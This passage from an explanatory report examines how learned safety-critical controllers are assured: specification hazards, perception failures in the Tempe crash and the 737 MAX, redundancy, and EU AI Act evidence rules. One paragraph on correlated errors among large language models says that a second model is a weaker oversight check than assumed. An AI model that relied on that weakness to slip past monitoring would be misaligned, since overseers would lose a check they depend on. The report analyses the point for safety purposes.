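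Of the three components, the verifier has advanced most. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, and it has. But AI's proofs for software libraries concern a modelled processor, which is far simpler than a city street. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area and notes that verified world models remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a checkable model of their surroundings as they learn. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error, but presents the complete system as a vision. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

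The critics have the stronger argument about broad claims such as "this AI cannot cause harm", but the proponents are right about narrower physical limits, where engineers can bound the dangerous behaviour and measure the bound. A regulator can therefore accept a proof about a safe gap, if there is evidence for the braking figures it uses, without accepting that the same method would work for a chatbot.

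### How to check a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification captures everything that matters, but several methods can find errors in it. One is hazard analysis, which starts from a possible accident and works back to how the system could cause it. A widely used form is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or held too long or too briefly. They then look for ways each dangerous case could arise.

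If the guard's brake command is "missing", the car hits the one ahead, and if it is "given when it shouldn't be", the car behind hits it. Asking whether the command could be "too short" might reveal that the guard releases the brakes before the gap is safe again. Asking the same questions about the A320's spoilers would have raised the possibility that they extend too late after touchdown. That possibility is easy to see in hindsight, but the quality of an analysis depends on how seriously the analysts take answers that seem unlikely.

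STPA also covers the people and organisations around a machine. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that complex systems often fail because components that each meet their requirements interact in unexpected ways, and that designers often miss this by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. Both analyses found hazards that nobody had recognised before.

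Independent reviewers can question cases that the developers have dismissed. According to the investigation that Koopman analyses, Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect their car to keep track of a pedestrian in such a crash. But reviewers can also miss the same cases as the developers. When Koopman and colleagues checked the original gap formula by comparing stopping distances, it passed. They found the missing case, a collision during braking, only when they modelled the whole manoeuvre.

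Simulating the specification this way takes little effort because it doesn't require the real controller. A short program can run two ideal cars that obey the rule exactly, try many combinations of speed and braking, and report a failure whenever the cars overlap. The program must detect collisions from the cars' positions, because judging safety by the gap formula would repeat the formula's mistake.

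Engineers can also search for harmful behaviour that the specification permits. They give a solver the rule and the assumptions, then use it to look for a case that satisfies both and still ends in a crash. They can also write useless or dangerous controllers and check whether these violate the rule. If a controller that never leaves its parking space passes, the specification needs a requirement to reach a destination. The rule is trivial if it permits a controller that leaves following mode just before every collision.

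Evidence from mathematics and software suggests that experts miss many errors in formal statements. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems included three faulty specifications. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues re-examined miniF2F, a set of competition problems that researchers had used for years to test AI provers. In more than half of the problems, the formal version didn't match the ordinary-language version. Some of the differences were only simplifications. But the problems were short mathematical statements with a clear intended meaning, which traffic rules seldom have.

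AI tools can help by translating a formal rule back into plain English, so that an engineer can compare it with the original intention. But if the same model wrote the rule, it may repeat its own misunderstanding. A regulator can test any reviewer, human or AI, by planting known errors in a copy of the specification. If the reviewer finds 15 of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 75%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a reviewer who spots every wrong number may still overlook a missing case.

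Errors that survive all these checks may show up only in service, and then the regulator depends on accurate reports. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California's vehicle regulator says that Cruise didn't mention it at their first meeting either, and that the regulator learned of it from another agency. By the time of those discussions, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about it, according to Koopman. Regulators who were told only about the first impact would have looked at the other driver and the car's braking, and missed the pull-over rule. Regulators should obtain the complete recordings, including everything the car did after it first stopped.

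## What if the system misperceives the world?

A guard can apply the right rule to the wrong facts. The cruise controller's guard works from two estimates, the gap and the speed of the car ahead. They come from the perception system, the part of the car that turns camera, radar and lidar readings into a list of nearby objects. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.) The guard therefore enforces

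estimated gap ≥ d(own speed, estimated speed of the car ahead),

and this keeps the real gap safe only if the estimates are right.

Suppose the following car is travelling at 30 m/s and its perception system reports the same speed for the car ahead, which is really doing 25. The guard accepts a gap of 83 m. But the car ahead can now stop in 39 m instead of 56, so the true safe gap is

15.4 + 124.0 − 39.1 ≈ 100 m.

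If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the following car hits it at about 42 km/h, even though its brakes work as well as the proof assumes. The car's log shows no violation because it contains the same wrong speed. If the perception system misses the car ahead altogether, the guard has no gap to enforce and lets the learned controller accelerate.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They think engineers can provide strong assurance for a guard that relies on conventional instruments, but not yet for one that needs machine learning to detect other road users.

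### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian"

Proving that the perception system is right would require a rule that a prover can work with. The gap rule qualifies because it is an inequality. The equivalent rule for a pedestrian detector would be "whenever the picture shows a pedestrian, the network reports one", which a prover could use only if "shows a pedestrian" were defined in terms of pixel values. Nobody has such a definition, and anyone who did could program the detector directly instead of training it.

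Developers usually fall back on examples and averages to specify what a perception system should do. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification", and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, apply it almost literally. They designed a hypothetical network that reads airport signs from an aircraft's camera, treated its training pictures as requirements, and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. They also required a precision of at least 95%, a figure they chose arbitrarily for the exercise. Their formula divides correct detections by the number of real signs. It therefore counts signs the network misses but not signs it reports that aren't there, which shows that even a simple statistical specification can omit a whole kind of error.

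*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets a stricter target for a network that finds runways: a failure probability of one in 10,000 per approach. This target doesn't define the correct output for each image, so a prover has no specification to check. The developer has to test the network instead, and by the 3/p rule needs about 30,000 representative approaches without a failure.

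What provers can handle is robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture don't change the answer. For a picture x₀ that the network labels correctly, the theorem is:

for every picture x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. With ε = 2, the theorem covers faint noise and a slight dimming of the whole picture. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian after one more step, because pixels at the edge of a dark coat may change by 100 or more. It also doesn't cover a sticker on a traffic sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby note that small images stuck to signs can make a classifier misread the signs.

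The tools have improved, but each proof still covers only images close to one picture. Some of the 2026 competition's problems for VGG16, the classifier with 138 million parameters, allow only one pixel to change. This fits what Bensalem and colleagues described in 2023, when methods could handle either small networks or changes to a few inputs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, guaranteed robustness has not yet scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

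A more basic objection, which faster tools won't remove, is that robustness is the wrong property. A regulator wants to know that the network detects what is there. A network that fails to detect a man in dark clothes, however the noise varies, is perfectly robust on that picture.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

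| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
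| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the woman was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it needed about 42 m to stop if it braked within the limits its designers had set. A guard that checked the car's plans against this list of objects would have found nothing in the way until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

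The specification was wrong too. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the software had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her movement, so the two faults made each other worse.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the system sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car was doing 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving and relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed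 Uber's weak risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and made the Volvo's emergency braking available again. Bloomfield and Rushby call the original method of combining the sensor data particularly poor. They say that better methods are now in use, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

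### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software can also misperceive the world. On the 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, became too large. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS (NTSB, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, 2019).

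On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the pilots didn't fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59° higher than the right, and another 157 people died.

Someone had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor during an earlier repair. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the aircraft accepted the sensor's wrong readings because the computer that passed them on labelled them "valid". That computer could detect a broken circuit, but not a bent vane or a bad calibration.

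Boeing had tested how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake, but it did this by moving the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS controls) directly in a simulator, without simulating a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots didn't react as Boeing had assumed. Even so, the reliance on a single sensor "met all certification requirements", according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by Business Jet Traveler. A regulator had accepted a safety analysis that treated mistaken activation separately from its most likely cause, a false sensor reading.

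The new software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. The comparison would have caught both errors, which were far above 5.5°, but it can't catch two sensors that are wrong by the same amount. It also doesn't show which sensor is right, which is acceptable here because the pilots can finish the flight without MCAS. A driverless car, however, has to perceive the road to finish its trip.

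### Stating the error as an assumption

If engineers know how large a measurement error can get, they can build it into the rule. Suppose the estimated speed of the car ahead is never wrong by more than ε, and the estimated gap never by more than δ. The guard then enforces

estimated gap − δ ≥ d(own speed, estimated speed − ε).

With ε = 1 m/s and δ = 2 m, the guard in the example would keep a gap of 89 m instead of 83 m. The theorem now covers the real gap, but requires one more assumption in A.

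A perception contract turns this assumption into a requirement on the perception system, such as "in the operating domain, the estimated speed is within 1 m/s of the true speed". One team proves that the car is safe if the contract holds, and another has to show that it does. This division is sensible, but the second task is still the hard one. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a project that verified contracts for detecting traffic lanes, but point out that conventional software can also detect lanes.

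A margin also can't cover a car that the system fails to detect, because there is no measurement to apply the margin to. The guard could assume that a stationary car stands just beyond the range of its sensors, and limit the speed accordingly. At 30 m/s, that would require about 139 m of reliable view. This protects against cars that are too far away to see, but not against one that the system overlooks at 60 m.

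### Conformal prediction

The developers still need a figure for ε. They can get one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Suppose they compare 999 speed estimates with readings from an accurate independent instrument and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next estimate comes from the same source as those 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th of the original errors. If that error is 1.4 m/s, the developers can set ε to 1.4 m/s.

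In general, with n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, ε is the error in place k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(new error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

This is a theorem, and it holds for any network, though a bad one gets a large ε. It assumes that the new data resemble the calibration data, in the strict sense that every ordering of old and new measurements is equally likely. If the developers calibrated in summer and the car drives in snow, the theorem no longer applies. Consecutive readings from one drive also break the condition, since ten readings of the same lorry give the developers little more information than one.

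The 99% is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of driving is in heavy rain, the bound could hold for 99.9% of readings in dry weather and only 82% in the rain, and still average 99%. Even without such differences, if a car takes ten readings a second, its errors would exceed the bound about 360 times an hour. The developers can ask for a smaller α, but the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration measurements to give any finite bound, so an α of one in a billion would require about a billion measurements. Conformal prediction is useful for setting a margin on ordinary errors, but for rare errors it has the same statistical limits as any other test.

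### Detecting unfamiliar input

Since these bounds fail when conditions change, developers can add a detector that compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if it looks too different. The car can then slow down or hand control to the driver.

False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but flags 5% of the familiar ones. Among 100,000 scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Drivers would soon ignore it, and engineers would be tempted to add a delay like Uber's.

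A network may also read an unfamiliar scene correctly and misread an ordinary one. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty angle-of-attack sensor gave a plausible reading that looked wrong only when compared with the other sensor's.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a related method, in which the perception system uses its current picture of the road to predict what the sensors should show next and treats a large difference as a warning. If a car it has been following suddenly vanishes, for example, the system can infer that something undetected may be hiding the car, such as a white lorry against pale clouds, and slow down. This could catch a flickering classification like the one in Tempe. It would help less with an object the system never detected, and Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for the approach.

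### Certified control

The guard can also require evidence. In certified control, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT proposed, the main system must send the guard a certificate with each planned action, and the guard carries out the action only if the certificate passes a simple check. To show that the lane ahead is clear, the main system might select lidar points that lie on the road surface. The guard checks that the points are at road height and so close together that no car could fit between them. A neural network can choose the points, because a bad choice only makes the check fail.

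This means the network no longer has to be trusted on that one question, but the lidar still does. A wet black road may also reflect too little light to complete a certificate, and the car would then brake on an empty road. The method also works only for facts that a short program can check from raw measurements. It can check that nothing solid stands on this stretch of road, but not whether a child is about to run out.

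### Redundant sensors

The oldest engineering remedy is a second channel. If a camera system and a radar system each miss a car with probability one in 100,000, both miss it with probability one in 10 billion only if their failures are independent. The same condition applies to Butler and Finelli's two programs.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also defeats the other channel, such as heavy spray. The shared failures alone have a probability of

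0.01 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is a thousand times worse. Making the independent failures even rarer would hardly change the total.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both channels fail |
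|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170,000 |

The last row is close to what they measured. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs and recorded which pictures each network got wrong. The correlation between the errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs made almost no difference. Training them on separate data helped most, but the correlation stayed above 0.5. A special training method could reduce it to zero, but only by making the individual networks worse. The overlap was strongest on the pictures the networks were most confident about, so a detector that flags low confidence would have missed many of the shared errors.

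These were small networks that got between 9% and 34% of the pictures wrong, and they all worked from ordinary images. Channels with different physics, such as camera and radar, may make much less correlated errors. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side, the correlation fell further, but not far enough to justify multiplying the failure rates. The experiment doesn't measure ρ for a real car, but it shows that an applicant can't assume ρ is zero.

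Measuring ρ takes a lot of data. If the developer knew the channels were independent, it could test each one in about 370,000 cases and claim a failure rate of one in 10 billion for the pair. But Butler and Finelli concluded for ordinary software, and Gottschalk and colleagues for neural networks, that showing independence takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, which here means roughly 30 billion cases. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can still gather enough evidence for modest confidence in independence.

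Language models have the same problem, which matters when a developer uses one model to check another, such as a software agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Both studies predate today's models, but if the trend has continued, a second strong model is a less independent check now than it was then.

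The evidence so far on real sensors shows how they can fail together, but not how often. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, lidar and radar. Vibration can shift the sensors relative to each other, so that each one works but they place the same car in different positions. A fault in the timing software can make the system combine a new camera picture with an old radar scan. Faults can also add up, as when fog hides the points that would have revealed a slight misalignment between sensors. Slow drift is especially hard to notice because the car keeps driving normally while the sensors' readings gradually diverge.

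Possenti and colleagues have also published software that inserts 94 such faults into recorded sensor data at four severity levels. A tester could use it to check whether the cruise controller detects a misaligned radar before the gap becomes unsafe. The software can't supply the failure rates needed for the redundancy sum.

How a developer connects the sensors also matters. Many cars combine camera, radar and lidar into a single picture of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls such sensors redundant but not independent, because a system designed to use all three may fail when mud covers the camera. The alternative is two complete systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each able to drive safely alone. The car then needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it will miss fewer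 obstacles but brake for the false alarms of both.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest basing the safety claim on a simple, conventionally engineered emergency brake and using a second learned system only to make sure the brake seldom has to act. Suppose the main system recognises a cardboard box on the road and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstruction and would stop the car abruptly. A second system that also treats the box as an unknown object could have changed lanes well before that. The second system's failures don't have to be independent of the main system's, provided the emergency brake can detect the obstacles that both miss.

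## What evidence does the EU AI Act ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test a high-risk AI system before they sell it, and to keep a file showing that it meets the Act's requirements. They must also remove risks by design as far as is technically feasible. The Act doesn't mention formal proof, and it doesn't rank proof, architecture and testing as grounds for believing that a constraint holds. The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in certain areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

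Most of the Act does not apply to the cruise controller because cars have their own approval law. But the Act applies directly to some water supply controllers, where the constraint can be a pressure limit instead of a minimum gap.

### A pressure ceiling for water pumps

Suppose a company sells a learned controller that sets the speed of a town's water pumps. It saves electricity, and it slows the pumps when it predicts pressure high enough to burst a main. The pressure at the pump outlet must never exceed 8 bar, and a guard enforces this constraint by limiting the pump speed.

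The pressure that this type of pump adds grows with the square of its speed and is highest when no water is flowing. If the pump adds at most 6 bar at 1,500 revolutions per minute, then at speed n and inlet pressure p the outlet pressure is at most

p + 6(n/1,500)² bar.

The guard allows only speeds at which this comes to 8 or less. The pump may run at up to 1,500 revolutions per minute when the inlet pressure is 2 bar, and at up to about 1,300 when it is 3.5 bar. The proof is a few lines long and holds for any speed the learned controller proposes.

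However, the formula assumes a steady flow. When moving water stops abruptly, the pressure rises by the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in the water's speed. If a valve slams shut on water moving at 0.5 m/s, and the wave travels at 1,000 m/s, the rise is

1,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 pascals,

or 5 bar. An outlet at 6 bar would reach 11, although the pump never exceeded its permitted speed.

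### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that must undergo an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as acting as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, states what the system is for. The pump company says its controller prevents burst mains, so the controller is high-risk. This fits *Recital 55* of the Act, which describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety.

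The company could also sell the same software only as a way to save electricity and leave the pressure ceiling to the guard. The amended Act excludes AI that only optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Similarly, in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but a system that forecasts electricity demand is not, because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

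An architectural guarantee can therefore exempt a learned component from the high-risk rules. This exemption is reasonable if the guard works, but the Act then doesn't require anyone to show that it does. The guard is a short program with a fixed rule, so it probably isn't an AI system under the Act either. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence about the guard as soon as a provider relies on it to avoid the high-risk category.

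The provider makes this classification itself. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wanted providers to notify the authorities where necessary when they decide that a system isn't high-risk. The Commission's classification guidelines may reduce disagreement over which systems are high-risk. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission published a draft in May and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

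### Reducing risk and testing

Article 9 of the amended EU AI Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add control measures where appropriate for risks it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need.

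Article 9 implies that design comes first, because it reserves control measures for risks "that cannot be eliminated". VDE, a German technical association, says instead that the article sets no order of priority and that the standard EN 18228 supplies one: safe design, then protective measures, then information.

This order covers ways of reducing risk, not the evidence that they work. It also doesn't settle where the guard belongs. A pump too weak to reach 8 bar would clearly be safe by design, but a guard on a stronger pump could count as design or as a control measure.

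Testing is the only kind of evidence that Article 9 names. Before sale, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The pump company therefore has to run tests even if it has proved that the guard works. This is sensible because the proof assumes an accurate inlet sensor and a steady flow, and tests can show whether those assumptions hold in a real network.

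The company chooses the threshold, though. If it promises that fewer than one in 10,000 pump starts will exceed the ceiling, the 3/p rule requires about 30,000 starts without a failure. If it promises fewer than one in 100, it needs only about 300. Fixing the threshold in advance stops the company from adjusting it to fit the results, but the company can still choose a lenient one.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The pump company can't rebuild the town's pipes to prevent surges, but it can state in the instructions that the 8 bar ceiling holds only if the utility fits relief valves. This puts an assumption of the proof in writing and leaves the utility to meet it.

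Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the article, redundancy may provide robustness, including through backup or fail-safe plans. This is the closest the Act comes to recognising an architectural guarantee, and the pump's guard would fit the description. But the article sets no conditions for such a backup, not even independence from the part that fails. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

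### Where a proof would go in the file

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. The list has no entry for proofs, but a provider could include a proof in the documentation.

| What a reviewer needs | Where the pump company could file it |
|---|---|
| The exact pressure rule and the reason for choosing 8 bar | Design specifications and the rationale for key choices |
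| The assumptions about flow and sensors | Assumptions behind those choices, and foreseeable sources of risk |
| Evidence that every speed command passes through the guard | Description of the architecture |
| The chip and the version of the program that the proof covers | Hardware description and software versions |
| The theorem, the proof and the checker's result | Validation procedures, or the solutions used in place of a harmonised standard |
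| Tests of the sensor, the delays and the guard | Test logs, with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed |
| The effect of retraining the controller | Changes planned in advance |

The list explicitly includes assumptions, but it doesn't specifically require the exact theorem or a description of the trusted base. The company could write "formally verified" under validation and attach only its test reports. An authority would have a good case for objecting that Article 11 requires "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form".

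Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may file a simplified version of the technical documentation on a form that the Commission has to create. If the form has no place to state assumptions, a reviewer will have to ask for them separately, because a burst water main does the same damage whatever the size of the company that wrote the software.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company works. These must cover design verification, as well as examination, testing and validation before, during and after development. Formal verification fits well among these procedures. For example, the pump company could commit to running the proof checker on every release of the guard and blocking any release that fails.

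### Who examines the evidence

Nobody outside the company has to look at the pump controller's technical file before sale. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, education and employment. Following the procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, checks the technical file against the requirements, and confirms that the development process and monitoring plan match the file. It can then declare that the system conforms.

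| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating and electricity, and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics otherwise | An outside body |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

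The outside assessors are called notified bodies. The 2026 amendment allows bodies already approved under product law to assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. It also introduces codes for the systems a body may assess, with separate codes for AI that processes images, text, or signals and audio, for example. The codes don't cover methods of assurance, so a provider can't tell from them whether a body's staff can read a formal proof.

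Self-assessment is particularly weak when the claim is that a constraint holds by construction. The pump company's engineers chose the ceiling, wrote the formula and assumed a steady flow. If they overlooked surges when they designed the guard, they may well overlook them again when they review the file. An outside engineer would be more likely to question the assumption of steady flow.

National market surveillance authorities can examine the system once it is on sale. For most of a provider's obligations, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The fines give the company a reason to be honest in its file, but an authority might not read the file until after a failure such as a burst water main.

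### Monitoring and changes after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

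A surge to 11 bar that didn't burst anything wouldn't meet that definition, even though it would break the constraint. The pump company would learn of it only if the monitoring plan recorded every pressure above 8 bar. The record should come from a sensor that the guard doesn't use.

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The term means a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An architectural guarantee could save work, because a company that retrains only the controller can argue that compliance with the pressure ceiling is unaffected. It would still have to check its declared accuracy. A change to the guard, or to the pump whose performance the formula describes, would undermine the proof.

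### Acceptable risk without a number

The phrase "judged to be acceptable" sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who judges. For the pump controller, the provider decides both how likely a burst main may be and whether the evidence is good enough. Critics would prefer a public limit. Under Levy and Perl's proposal for statistical certificates, for example, an authority would first set the acceptable failure probability.

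No single figure could suit a law that covers exam marking, border control and water pressure, but the law could set separate figures for physical hazards such as a burst water main. Aviation has long used one for catastrophic failures.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* instead connects acceptable residual risk with proportionality and with the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth.

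Suppose a second inlet sensor costs €10,000 and cuts the chance of a €2 million burst over the controller's life from 2% to 0.1%. It saves €38,000 on average, so the company has to fit it, even though no one has decided what risk is acceptable. But if the company estimates the original chance at 0.2%, the average saving falls to €2,000, and the company can argue that the sensor isn't worth fitting. Where no limit is set, the principle relies on an estimate of the risk, which the provider usually supplies.

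The testing threshold that Article 9 requires is a partial remedy. The provider must write down a number before the tests, and an authority can later challenge it as too lenient for the system's purpose. Published figures for similar systems would make that challenge much easier.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

Those figures, or at least methods for choosing them, could come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to describe its own solution and be ready to defend it.

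CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations preparing most of the AI standards, are late. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had proposed that the rules start only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on the two dates at the latest. The adopted text fixes the dates, so the rules will apply from then even if the standards are still missing.

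If that happens, a company selling face recognition would need an outside body to assess its system, unless the Commission had adopted common specifications as a substitute and the company applied them. The pump company would still assess itself, but without a standard to measure against.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), already describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The pump company could list it in the technical file as a relevant standard, but it creates no presumption of conformity until a harmonised standard adopts it. It also doesn't cover the guard, which isn't a neural network. If the harmonised standard on robustness accepts only test results, a provider with a proof will have to run those tests as well to get the presumption.

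The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that serve the AI Act and product law together, so that manufacturers don't have to test and document the same thing twice. These joint standards are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for each law, so they are likely to arrive even later.

Systems already on the market get further relief. If the pump company lawfully sells one unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include a controller for a municipal water utility, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigning a guard that needs improvement.

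### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Annex I lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, the Act's AI requirements apply directly and become part of the existing product assessment. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in those products, and they don't include the requirements on risk management, documentation and robustness.

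These sectors already have their own approval systems. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. The cruise controller's developers therefore don't have to prepare an Annex IV file. They will have to meet whatever requirements the Commission adds to vehicle type approval, and the Act sets no deadline for adding them. An AI system that controls traffic lights, by contrast, is a safety component in road traffic under Annex III, so the Act covers it directly.

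The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B and gave firmer instructions for it than for cars. By 2 August 2028, new rules under the Machinery Regulation must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

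The move could subject the same pump controller to different assessment rules depending on how it is sold, even though the risk to the mains is the same. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer that builds the controller into a pump may therefore need an outside assessment, although it isn't clear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. A software company selling the controller to a water utility can do the assessment itself.

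The amendment wrote the duty to take account of the AI requirements into seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, so that the duty covers all the relevant kinds of detailed rule. The legislators call this a technical correction, and EASA has already proposed rules based on it.

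## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

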